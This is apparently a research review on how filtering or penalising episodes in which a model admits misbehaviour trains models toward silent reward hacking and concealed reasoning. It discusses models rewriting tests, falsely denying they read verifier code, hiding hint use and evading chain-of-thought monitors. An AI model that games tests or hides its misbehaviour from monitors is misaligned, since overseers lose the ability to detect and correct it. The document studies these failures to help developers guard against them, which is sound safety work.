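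The divergence is the exact sum of two parts, one for pressure on the act and one for pressure on disclosure. The first compares the misbehaviour rates before and after filtering. The second is the misbehaviour rate after filtering multiplied by −ln(1 − *d*), because all the remaining hacks are silent, whereas only a share 1 − *d* were silent before filtering. In the running example, the act accounts for 0.048 nats and disclosure for 0.035. On the tempting prompt, the act accounts for 0.24 nats and disclosure for 1.03, about four-fifths of the total. This split needs no assumption about logits, but it describes only the target, not how far a given amount of training moves the model towards it.

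Developers should calculate the pressure separately for each prompt and then average. If the hacks in the running example all come from the 1,111 tempting episodes, the average is 0.14 nats, but the pooled acceptance rate of 92% still gives 0.08. Refilling also acts to reduce the average over prompts, since the objective Davis and Recht derive is the average of ln *a*. If other checks remove episodes too, *a* should be the acceptance rate among episodes that passed those checks, so that the result measures only the effect of the disclosure rule.

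### Distillation

In distillation the episodes come from a teacher, so the student's average gradient over them is no longer zero. Training on the teacher's unfiltered episodes makes the student more like the teacher. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that SFT on expert data in general replaces the model's own successful outputs with someone else's, so the link between SFT and the policy gradient is no longer an identity.

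For any given weights, the summed gradient on the filtered episodes equals the summed gradient on all episodes minus the contribution of the deleted ones. Deletion is therefore still equivalent to penalizing those episodes when compared with unfiltered distillation, but not when compared with the student before training.

Filtering can look helpful when the student is compared with one trained on the unfiltered data, but harmful when it is compared with itself before training. Suppose the running example describes the teacher, and the student initially misbehaves in 1% of episodes and discloses 80% of that misbehaviour. If the student copies the unfiltered data exactly, it will misbehave in 10% of episodes, including 2.0% silently. If it copies the filtered data, it will misbehave in 2.2%, all silently. The filter prevents most of the misbehaviour the student would have picked up, but the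 student's silent misbehaviour still grows from 0.2% to 2.2% of episodes, and it no longer discloses any misbehaviour.

One line of theory connects SFT on other models' episodes to RL. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that SFT on curated data raises a lower bound on the RL objective when the reward only marks success or failure. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the proof. It writes the student's success rate as a weighted average over the teacher's episodes, where each episode's weight *u* is the student's probability of producing it divided by the teacher's, and then applies the inequality *u* ≥ 1 + log *u*. The two sides are equal only at *u* = 1, so the bound is tight when the student matches the teacher and can be very loose when it doesn't.

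With a disclosure-based filter, "success" in this result means the filter would not flag the episode. The bound therefore doesn't cover misbehaviour that the student doesn't mention. How much less a real student discloses may also depend on whether its hacks resemble the teacher's. The data contain no examples of silence about kinds of hack the teacher never used, so the student might still disclose those.

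### Repeated rounds

Developers often repeat the cycle of sampling from the newly trained model, filtering the samples, and training again. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used only rejection sampling for its Llama 2 chat models until the fourth version, and trained the third version only on samples from the second. Meta selected answers in those rounds with a reward model, not by whether they disclosed anything, but the same loop could include any filter.

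Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) study such a loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. A user sees several samples and tends to pick the one with the highest reward, and the next model trains only on the picks. They prove that if each new model fits its data perfectly, the loop converges to the original model restricted to its highest-reward outputs. If every episode without a disclosure gets the highest reward, the loop ends at the same mixture that one pass of a perfect disclosure-based filter produces. More rounds don't change the ratio of silent hacks to clean work, because the selection never favours one over the other.

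Selection can also shift traits that it doesn't target. Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image generator on the samples that a classifier labelled most confidently, keeping 2,500 of 50,000 in each round. The criterion ignored an image's class, yet the classes drifted towards very unequal shares. When they mixed real images back in at each round, the shares stayed roughly equal. Mixing original episodes back into a disclosure-filtered set should similarly slow the drift towards non-disclosure, but it would also bring back the disclosed hacks the developer wanted to remove. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies a loop in which a verifier filters the data, and includes a proof for linear regression. The trained model converges to the knowledge encoded in the verifier, and if the verifier is slightly biased, early improvement can stall or reverse. Loops that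 involve several models are less predictable. Recycling data between models can amplify, dampen or reverse the effect of curation, according to a survey of earlier work in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026).

If the filter misses some disclosures, the model reaches the endpoint gradually. The table shows this for the prompt with *m* at 90% and *d* at 80% when the filter catches half of the disclosures in each round, assuming that each new model exactly reproduces the mixture of episodes it trained on.

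| Rounds completed | Episodes the filter would flag | Disclosed misbehaviour | Silent misbehaviour | Clean episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 72% | 18% | 10% |
| 1 | 28% | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| 2 | 20% | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| 3 | 12% | 24% | 49% | 27% |
| 5 | 4% | 7% | 60% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 64% | 36% |

After ten rounds, clean work has become more common, but the model still hacks in 64% of episodes on this prompt, down from 90%, and now discloses almost none of those hacks. A developer who monitors only the flags would see the flag rate fall from 36% to 0.1% and think the project had succeeded. An eleventh round would change almost nothing, because the filter has hardly anything left to delete.

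## Experiments that penalised models for revealing misbehaviour

The closest experiments on real models penalised disclosures but kept the episodes containing them in training. The results are still relevant to filters, because deleting an episode acts like giving it a reward of −1 on the first training step. The comparison is weaker after that step, and each study also differs from a filter in its own ways.

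The best-known early result is in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). A coding agent had to make a repository's unit tests pass while GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, read its chain of thought for signs of cheating. The monitor worked well at first because the agent openly stated its plans to cheat. In one run, it wrote that it could skip all the tests, and then did so. OpenAI next lowered the agent's reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. The agent cheated less than one trained without the penalty and completed more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained. In one such case, the agent reasoned about possible causes of a bug, then replaced a failing check with a line that does nothing.

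The misbehaviour rate and the disclosure rate therefore fell together, as they do in data filtered by disclosure. Hiding was unusually easy here because the monitor read only the chain of thought, so an agent could cheat openly elsewhere without being detected. The agent also produced new attempts for the same monitor throughout the run, whereas a filter usually processes a dataset once.

OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure directly on the chain of thought. The advice still allows them to penalise bad outputs, which is safe only if changing a model's answers does not also change its reasoning.

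### A penalty on the output alone

Drori and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, found that penalising a small model's output can also change its reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. In their simplest test, the model read which objects had set off a detector, worked out whether a new object would do so, and answered with a brief explanation. The researchers penalised the word "detector" in the explanation but not in the chain of thought, and in some runs it disappeared from both.

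That puzzle involves no misbehaviour, so their second task is more relevant. The model had a terminal and a folder containing one Python script, verifier.py. The task was to find the size of the largest island of ones in a grid of zeros and ones. The model submitted its number by running the script, which compared it with a stored answer. The researchers had shifted the stored answer by a random amount, so an honest solution always failed. To pass, the model had to read the answer out of the script or rewrite the script to accept anything.

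The model wrote a short explanation with each command. In one set of runs, the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth", which came from the name of the variable that held the answer. The phrase almost vanished from the chain of thought, and the model did as well on the task as before. It still read the variable but typically called it the "answer".

In another set of runs, GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the model mentioned reading the verifier's code. The judge saw the model's explanations but not its commands or chain of thought. These mentions became rarer in both the explanations and the chain of thought. Early in training, the model's chain of thought mentioned that it had read the code, but later the model attempted the puzzle again without mentioning the code.

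In most episodes, the model didn't just stay silent about reading the file with the verifier's code, but claimed in the same turn that it couldn't see the code. The researchers saw nothing like this without the penalty. Counting the episodes left after filtering would not reveal that a model under pressure might start making false denials.

Because honest solutions always failed, the pass rate is close to the cheating rate. In runs of 10,000 episodes, it averaged 93.8% without the penalty and 82.6% with the judge's penalty, so the penalty discouraged some cheating. The judge's score for the chain of thought, where a higher score means more talk of reading the code, fell from about 0.32 to about 0.13. In a single run of 40,000 episodes, the score fell to 0.05, but the pass rate was 87%. One run is weak evidence for a trend, but if it is typical, longer training removed most of the remaining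 disclosure and brought back some of the cheating. Silent misbehaviour also fell and then rose in the previous section's toy model, although the cause there was imitation, while here the model earned a reward for every pass.

If a failed attempt earns nothing and this penalty equals the reward for passing, an admitted cheat that passes earns a net reward of zero, the same as a failure. Rejection sampling with a disclosure-based filter also treats the two alike, because it discards both. If the penalty is smaller, an admitted cheat still earns more than a failure, so the penalty is milder than the filter.

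REINFORCE also samples new episodes after each update, so the pressure against disclosure continues as long as the model discloses anything. A filter applied once to a fixed dataset can move the model only towards the mix of episodes that remains after filtering. Repeated rounds of sampling, filtering and training are closer to what Drori and colleagues tested.

### How the penalty reaches the reasoning

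Drori and colleagues call the effect *feedback spillover* and propose two mechanisms. In *parametric* spillover, the same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so training the model to write safe-looking outputs may make everything it writes look safer.

*Conditional* spillover arises because the model writes its output after its reasoning and is influenced by it. If the reasoning mentions the script, the explanation is more likely to mention it as well and incur the penalty. Training then favours reasoning that leaves the script out, even though no judge ever reads the reasoning. The REINFORCE update for one episode shows how this happens:

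update = (task reward + penalty) × (∇ log *p*(reasoning) + ∇ log *p*(output | reasoning))

Here the penalty is a negative number. It depends only on the output, but it multiplies both gradients.

The same algebra applies to deletion. A filter that rejects an episode because of its closing message also removes the reasoning that led to it, so kept(*y*) in the earlier derivation multiplies the same two gradients. Conditional spillover should therefore occur under deletion too, at least on the first step. A developer can't protect the chain of thought just by filtering only on the final answer.

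The group's follow-up paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026), tests a remedy for each mechanism. *Mind & Face* uses one model for the reasoning and another for the output, so the two share no weights. *Reward targeting* removes the product of the penalty and the reasoning gradient from the update, so only the task reward trains the reasoning.

In the terminal task with the larger Qwen3-8B, combining both remedies eliminated the spillover and kept the reward high. In a second setting, Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and the researchers penalised it for writing out the expanded derivative in its output. The expanded form also disappeared from the chain of thought, and the two remedies together restored most of it. This setting gives weaker evidence of hiding, because the model could have switched to the product rule, which doesn't need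 the expanded form.

The remedies did worse when Qwen3-4B answered questions that it could get right only by using a hint in the prompt. With an ordinary penalty on mentioning the hint, the model kept using it but mentioned it much less often in its reasoning. The two remedies together preserved the mentions but reduced the training reward almost to zero, and each remedy alone also lowered the reward. The paper's abstract claims a *Pareto improvement*, meaning that the remedies improve monitoring or task performance without making the other worse, but this describes only two of the three settings.

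The follow-up is consistent with earlier findings that models keep their reasoning visible when they need it to solve the task, because the model didn't need the text that disappeared. Admissions of cheating are usually unnecessary for the task too. For example, a model may need to work out how to read the stored answer, but it doesn't need to write that doing so is cheating.

### Objections to the experiments

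One commenter criticised the research note for using a single cheating task, for which the model could learn narrow habits, and a cheat easy enough to need little or no reasoning. The researchers had also designed the penalty to cause concealment, and had even removed the command from the text the judge read. They had sabotaged the task, so the model could earn the task reward only by cheating. The commenter also thought the fall in the pass rate could be good news, either because training a model to hide its cheating lowers its performance or because the penalty reduces bad behaviour.

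The researchers accepted the caveats but said the longer run made them reluctant to conclude that concealment reduces performance. When asked how many set-ups they had tried before finding an effect, they said both word penalties were their first attempts. They tried a few prompts for the judge and reported the first one for which the output penalty seemed to converge.

The sabotage is the most important caveat when applying the result to a filter. With *m* at 94% and an illustrative *d* of 50%, the toy calculation in the previous section gives about eight times as much pressure on disclosure as on the act. The task reward then pushes the act up further. In ordinary data with an *m* of 10%, the balance should be much more favourable, except on tasks with faulty tests that a model can pass only by cheating.

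Other commenters suspected that the model was too small to treat its reasoning and its answer as different kinds of text, and expected less spillover in larger models. The follow-up used models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the question remains open for commercial models. Some commenters also wondered whether penalising a word makes the model less likely to write it anywhere. The researchers agreed that this was a strong reason to distrust the word-penalty results on their own, and said they had added the judge for that reason.

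### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

The evidence from commercial models concerns much weaker pressure, which developers applied by mistake. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that the chain of thought had influenced, or could have influenced, rewards in some RL runs, against its policy. An automated scan found the problem in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two mini models. OpenAI saw no clear reduction in monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning), but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

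The AI safety group Redwood Research saw a draft of OpenAI's report and assessed its evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026). OpenAI had shown that graders' access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the scores they gave. OpenAI's monitorability score also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the monitorability score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran separate experiments that deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought. All but one of these affected more samples than the accidents had, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially.

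Redwood Research said that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. It still worried about rare disclosures. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes and the grader marked down only those. The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals without changing the rest of its reasoning, so its monitorability score would stay the same. The grader scored 1.5% of the episodes, so about 15 episodes in a million would be enough for this scenario. (The review gives this figure as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high.) Redwood put the chance that the grading had suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or something similarly concerning at roughly 3%.

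Redwood argued that weak pressure can matter because frontier RL runs are so large. It assumed that the effect grows in proportion to the amount of training, as one would expect for plain policy gradients with small steps. If access to the chain of thought changed 1% of the affected grades, which the measurements couldn't rule out, it changed 0.015% of all grades. Redwood guessed that a run might use ten trillion tokens, in which case 0.015% would be 1.5 billion tokens. It considered it plausible that this was more RL than in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines.

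A disclosure-based filter applies far more pressure per episode than a grader that accidentally sees the model's reasoning. In the running example, the filter removes 8% of the data, about 500 times the share of grades that changed under Redwood's assumption. It also always works against disclosure, while an ordinary grader might ignore an admission or even reward it. OpenAI's reassuring result therefore doesn't show that a filter is safe. But a filter on a small dataset wouldn't necessarily do more harm than an accident in a very large RL run, because the total effect also depends on the number of episodes.

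Anthropic's accident affected a larger share of training. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of RL episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. In some cases, preference models, which are trained to score the quality of answers, had access too. The error was confined to training on graphical interface use, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

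Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it's plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task undetected, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time with long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The error is a poor explanation for this increase, because Opus 4.6 had it too and Mythos Preview was also much more capable.

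Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for letting such errors recur. Another error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in less than 0.01% of samples, near the end of training, and unclear priorities had led to exposure in Opus 4. Redwood suggested that developers could detect exposure by altering the reasoning and checking whether the reward changes. But its researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the accidents were the main problem. He guessed that Anthropic's models put much less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's, largely because training in effect worked against the chain of thought in other ways. He thought the most likely cause was that training on outputs also affected the reasoning, since the models don't sharply separate thinking from answering.

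The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought out of training, and said that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave. OpenAI's own disclosure came later. Therefore, even if a model still discloses a good deal, this does not prove that its training had no effect on disclosure.

Anthropic also reports a practice closer to deleting episodes. It trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models, some of which had passed through filters with access to the chain of thought. Such filters select against disclosure to the extent that admitting misbehaviour makes them reject a transcript. Anthropic says training on older transcripts is the main indirect incentive it knows of that affects how the reasoning looks. The models that produced those transcripts were themselves trained on older ones, in a chain going back to models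 with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Later models could learn the same omission without any new penalty.

Anthropic later added RL tasks that penalised destructive workarounds and similar behaviour. It gave no reward for completing these tasks, because such a reward could encourage more covert versions of the behaviour. Building a coding dataset by rejection sampling keeps that incentive.

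These findings may not hold for newer models. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* (2026), GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to modify its reasoning in 60.9% of cases in OpenAI's tests, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

### When a model starts to conceal hints

In a case study, Arav Dhoot (2026) looked for concealment at successive stages of training in OLMo-3, a model with public checkpoints from several stages. Dhoot compared the pretrained model with the versions after SFT, *direct preference optimization* (DPO) and a final stage of RL with automatically checked rewards. DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

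Dhoot used 100 multiple-choice questions and ran each one 20 times at every stage. Each question came with a hint, which was a wrong answer in a block of metadata. The pretrained model had answered each question correctly in at least two of four attempts without the hint. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether the model had followed the hint and, if so, whether its reasoning hid the hint's influence.

The pretrained model followed the hint about one time in ten. It had the highest concealment rate, but mostly because it repeated the question at great length or gave its answer before any reasoning. After SFT, the model followed the hint nearly twice as often but concealed it in only 43% of those cases. About half the time, it worked out the correct answer, pointed out the conflict with the metadata, and then gave the hinted answer anyway.

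After DPO, the model followed the hint slightly less often, but concealed this in more than half of the cases where it did. It often changed a constant or dropped a minus sign so that the calculation gave the hinted answer. The RL stage made the model follow the hint even less often and left concealment about the same. A smaller test on another set of questions showed a broadly similar pattern.

Based on these rounded figures, the SFT model silently followed the hint in just over 8% of its answers. The DPO model probably did so about as often, but followed the hint openly less often. If so, much of the rise in the concealment rate came from the drop in open cases. A filter that deletes open cases raises the rate in the same way.

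DPO trains the model against the rejected answers, so it resembles a penalty more than deletion. Dhoot didn't isolate which features of the preference data caused the change. The rejected answers may have included open admissions of using a hint, or the preferred ones may have sounded more confident. The model's open self-doubt disappeared at the same stage, which fits the second explanation. SFT, which trains by imitation, produced the most candid version of this model, so imitation does not in itself make a model conceal more, and its effect depends on which episodes the developer leaves in.

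## Experiments that trained models on filtered data

No published experiment seems to have tested a disclosure-based filter directly. To do so, researchers would delete the episodes in which a model disclosed its misbehaviour, train a model on the rest, and use an independent detector to measure how often the new model misbehaves and how often it discloses this. Several experiments come close, but in each the researchers either filtered for something else or measured something else.

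The closest experiment is in *AuditBench*, which fine-tuned models on conversations with the confessions edited out. Before this training, the models often confessed to their hidden behaviours when asked. Afterwards, they confessed far less often on 50 new prompts but still showed the behaviours. So a model can learn not to confess by imitating transcripts without confessions, even when confessing isn't penalised. *AuditBench* also trained other versions against the original confessions, using a method called KTO, and these confessed even less.

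Editing transcripts is a stronger treatment than deleting them, though, because the edited transcripts show the model evading questions. The researchers also measured confessions they were trying to extract, whereas a filter mostly removes episodes in which the model volunteers an admission.

Fine-tuning can also increase disclosure. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model to admit in its reasoning when a cue in the prompt had influenced its answer. On kinds of cue that it had not seen in training, the share of influenced answers with an admission rose from 8% to 43%. After RL that rewarded the model for following cues, the share reached 94%, compared with 12% for a model that went through the same RL without the fine-tuning.

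Both experiments used data that researchers had built to change disclosure. Deleting 8% of a general dataset, as in the running example, is a much milder intervention.

### The objection that filtering is too weak

Rosser and Lee provide the best evidence for the view that deleting episodes hardly changes a model, in which case a disclosure-based filter would do little damage. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 checkpoint on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of a question and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples by likely influence, deleted the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. They tried several ranking methods, including an LLM judge that read every example and a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. For most behaviours, no method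 did better than deleting the same number of examples at random.

Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but deleting the top 10% of examples did not make the model use such wording less. The model also did not use bold text in fewer answers after Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from the training data.

Only refusals of harmful requests became rarer when Rosser and Lee deleted the examples responsible. In a second test, training on coding problems alone brought out most of the behaviours but did not raise the refusal rate. Rosser and Lee suspect that the checkpoint had already learned most of the behaviours as part of acting like an assistant, so any assistant-like data would bring them out, while refusal depended on particular examples.

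Deleting 800 admissions from 10,000 episodes could remove much of a model's habit of admitting hacks if it learned the habit from particular examples, but might leave the habit nearly intact if candour is part of its general manner as an assistant. The experiment with cues shows that examples can teach a model to admit things, but not that a model would stop doing so without them. Rosser and Lee also used a light fine-tuning method on 1% of the original dataset, and none of their seven behaviours was misconduct or the reporting of it.

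The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had similar trouble with filters and traced part of it to the teacher, the model that writes the training answers. The team trained a base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data, changing only which model had written the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both traits largely disappeared when it trained on OLMo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

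To find the prompts behind the effect, the team picked out the 734 of the 10,000 where one of the two answers mentioned a date. When the researchers replaced Gemini's answers to only those prompts with OLMo's, the student stopped doubting the date. When they deleted the prompts instead, almost nothing changed. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that had led to role play.

The researchers listed seven hypotheses for why such filters fail and did not settle on one. The answers left after filtering may contain milder versions of the trait that are hard to spot, or the student may infer from them what sort of assistant it is supposed to be. Another possible cause is *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated data because both models started from the same weights. That is unlikely here, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started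 from different weights.

### What the objection leaves standing

If the same leakage happens with disclosure, the episodes left after filtering might carry enough of the teacher's candour for the student to keep disclosing. But the teacher's willingness to hack could pass to the student in the same way. A developer who defends a disclosure-based filter by saying that deletion barely changes a model is also implying that the filter does little to reduce hacking, which is the main reason for using it.

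Some evidence suggests that a bad tendency can survive the removal of its visible signs from training data. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic agent episodes, some of which included harmful steps such as slowing down another program. In a test scenario, the model leaked confidential information in 24.9% of runs, up from 4.6% before the training. Dixit then repeated the training after using Gemini 2.5 Flash to remove every harmful step, and the model still leaked in 24.6% of runs. When the training episodes were ones Gemini had written to be harmless from the start, the model leaked in 15.5% of runs.

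So roughly nine percentage points seem to come from some trace of the harmful intent that remained in the episodes, perhaps the choice or order of tools. Dixit did not identify it. The result comes from one base model and one test prompt. Dixit also cut only steps out of episodes, and deleting whole episodes might have worked better. The episodes contained no reasoning text, so there were no admissions in them to remove.

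Stricter filters can leave too little data to train on. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), a teacher model is told to have a particular trait while it answers ordinary prompts, and two filters remove the answers that reveal the trait. The first filter searches for keywords. The second uses GPT-5 mini to rate each answer three times for any explicit, implicit or hidden sign of the trait, and keeps only answers with an average rating of zero. For two traits, acting distressed and threatening the user, the second filter removed nearly every answer in one version of the dataset, and the researchers had to relax the threshold.

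Filtering works very well in other cases, so the objection can't be a general rule. Rosser and Lee tested their methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on risky advice can cause *emergent misalignment*, where a model gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to the training topic. Each method deleted the 6,000 examples it ranked as most responsible for the misalignment, leaving 6,000.

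| How they chose what to delete | Risky examples among the 6,000 left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| Gradient-based influence estimate | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Change in activations | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 163 | 0.00% |
| True source labels | 0 | 0.00% |

Without any deletion, the rate was 18.72%. The gradient-based method left fewer risky examples than the activation method, but the model trained on its filtered data gave about twice as many misaligned answers. If that isn't due to variation between training runs, the kind of bad example left in the data matters as well as the number. That is a concern for disclosure-based filters because the bad examples they leave are those the model didn't disclose.

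Later training won't necessarily undo the effects of filtering. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had been through only pretraining and SFT. The two versions scored similarly on safety tests, including one for reward hacking. The team doesn't claim that this holds for other model families. One commenter suggested that the scores were similar because Google's RL for safety doesn't do much.

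### When a few hacks are enough

As the table shows, the LLM judge left 163 risky examples, 2.7% of the data, and the model gave no misaligned answers. The disclosure-based filter in the running example leaves a similar share, 200 silent hacks or 2.2%. The result seems encouraging for imperfect filters, but Rosser and Lee tested their model straight after SFT, and a bad tendency can be invisible at that point and still affect what happens next.

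In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) followed a small number of hacks through both SFT and RL. The model must solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one Python file for its solution and another containing the test. It can solve the puzzle, or it can change the numbers or rewrite the test so that anything passes. The researchers can always tell which it did by checking the arithmetic against the original puzzle.

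The experiment used about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, filtered to the 15,599 that passed the test. Many developers filter their data this way. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer. About 1.2% of the remaining solutions were hacks, which is about 187 episodes, close to the 200 in the running example.

After SFT on this data, the students almost never hacked. The researchers then ran RL with a reward for passing the test by any means. Within 100 steps, several models began to hack, and Qwen2.5-7B eventually did so in up to 96% of attempts. Qwen2.5-7B had not learned to hack from RL alone, and only two of the eight models tested did.

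The researchers also tested whether the hacks in the SFT data were responsible. They removed all of them, using the true solution check, and repeated the RL with Qwen2.5-7B. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved more puzzles honestly than under any other remedy they tried. So a filter that uses an independent detector and catches every hack can make a large difference, even when it removes only about one episode in 80.

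Khalifa and colleagues did not record how many of o4-mini's hacks came with an admission. If the figure were 80%, a disclosure-based filter would leave about 37 silent hacks, or 0.24% of the data. They did not test a share that low, so nobody knows whether it would be enough to start the hacking. They did test sets of 2,000 episodes in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and hacking started sooner with larger shares. In Llama 3.2 3B, hacking climbed to around 80% with all three shares. In two small Qwen models, it ended at about 19% and 40% with the 5% set, compared with 45% to 52% with the larger shares.

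Llama 3.1 8B, however, hardly hacked at all after training on the original set with 1.2% hacks, and two smaller models' hacking rates stayed below 20%. The second stage also rewarded hacking, because the RL task had the same loophole as the SFT data. A few leftover hacks should matter less if a developer has closed the loophole before RL, but they may still do harm. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's hacking rate rose from 4% to 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, even though the RL had used only the arithmetic puzzle.

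The students may have copied o4-mini's method of cheating, which is the most suggestive detail for disclosure. Qwen2.5-7B, whose fine-tuning data included o4-mini's hacks, almost always overwrote the test. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to hack through RL alone changed the target number instead. The comparison is weak because the two models differ in size as well as training. But if SFT passes on the method of a hack, it could also pass on whether the model mentions it, and after disclosure-based filtering, none of the remaining examples would mention the hack. *Countdown-Code* therefore supports the claim that a small remainder can teach misbehaviour, but it does not yet provide evidence that the remainder teaches models to stay silent about it.

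### Honest answers that taught hacking

A perfect filter on outcomes can still leave something harmful in the data. In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the listed tests was wrong. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases for the wrong ones. The model hacked 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, filtered out any remaining hacks, and checked the result by hand.

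They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these honest answers with the system prompt removed. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked more than it had before training, and nearly as often as a model trained only on hacks with the prompt left in place.

The answers were honest, but the reasoning before them often focused on the tests. The model mentioned the test cases in half of its reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. The researchers concluded that training had reinforced this focus. In GPT-4o-mini and each of the other OpenAI models they tried, training on the same answers produced more hacking without the system prompt than with it.

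The increase in hacking depended on removing the prompt. When the researchers trained on the honest answers with the original prompt in place, hacking fell, as expected when a model trains on its own good behaviour. The experiment is therefore not evidence that ordinary filtering backfires, but it does show that episodes can teach hacking even when they contain no hacks. This fits the view that deleting bad outcomes is a weak way to control a trait.

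The result also gives some support to disclosure-based filters. A filter that looks for talk of cheating in the reasoning would delete many of the episodes where the model fixates most on the tests, and that might reduce hacking. One of the researchers guessed that halving the share of answers whose reasoning mentions the tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models. Earlier evidence from Anthropic suggested that open reasoning about a temptation makes good training data. The two findings can both be true if the content of the reasoning matters. A keyword filter would not distinguish an agent that refuses to cheat because the user needs working code from one that looks for a way to pass a broken test and then happens not to use it, so it would delete both episodes.

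### Dropping flagged attempts or penalising them

Penalty experiments have shown models learning to hide misbehaviour, so it matters whether dropping an episode has a similar effect to penalising it. Researchers compared the two in RL by training Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could pass by redefining the function that checked its answer. With no countermeasure, the model ended up hacking 79% of the time. The researchers then used various detectors to flag hacks, and either penalised the flagged attempts or dropped them from training.

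With a perfect detector, both methods worked. Hacking was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with dropping. The small difference arose because some attempts solved the problem correctly but also redefined the checking function, and the detector did not count these as hacks. They stayed in training and became more common, so the model kept tampering with the function.

The gap between dropping flagged attempts and penalising them was wider with imperfect detectors. Across all the detectors, hacking rose sharply in four of the runs with dropping and in only one of the runs with penalties. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, two of the three runs with dropping ended in hacking. Dropping reduced coding ability by 2.3 percentage points less than penalising did, because a false alarm discards an honest attempt instead of punishing it.

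These results don't apply directly to SFT. The experiments used GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares the reward for each attempt with the average for attempts on the same prompt. A dropped attempt has no influence on the update, as if it had earned the average reward. In SFT on a model's own episodes, deletion initially acts as a penalty. The benchmark therefore probably understates how strongly an SFT filter discourages what it deletes, whether that is the hack or the admission.

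Some of the failed runs also showed signs that the model was learning to evade the detector, even though dropping a flagged attempt carries no penalty. Haiku was less accurate on long answers, and in one run the answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens on average. By the end, almost every attempt that Haiku let through was a hack. In a run that used a probe, the hacks it missed contained more code comments that misdescribed the code, but also more that admitted the code was only a placeholder, so these hacks were not simply less candid. Each pattern comes from a single run, and the researchers called the one in the probe run speculative. The model also had 200 rounds of new attempts in which to find the detector's blind spots, far more than a one-off filter allows.

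## How to test whether a filter selects against disclosure

A developer can run three tests on a disclosure-based filter, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources. The first needs only the filter and a few hundred transcripts, the second needs reliable labels, and the third needs retraining.

### The edit test

The test is to run the filter on two versions of an episode that contain the same actions and differ only in whether they include the admission. If the filter keeps one version and deletes the other, the admission changed the decision. This adapts Redwood Research's suggestion for detecting accidental grading of the chain of thought, in which a change counts only if it exceeds the reward's usual random variation.

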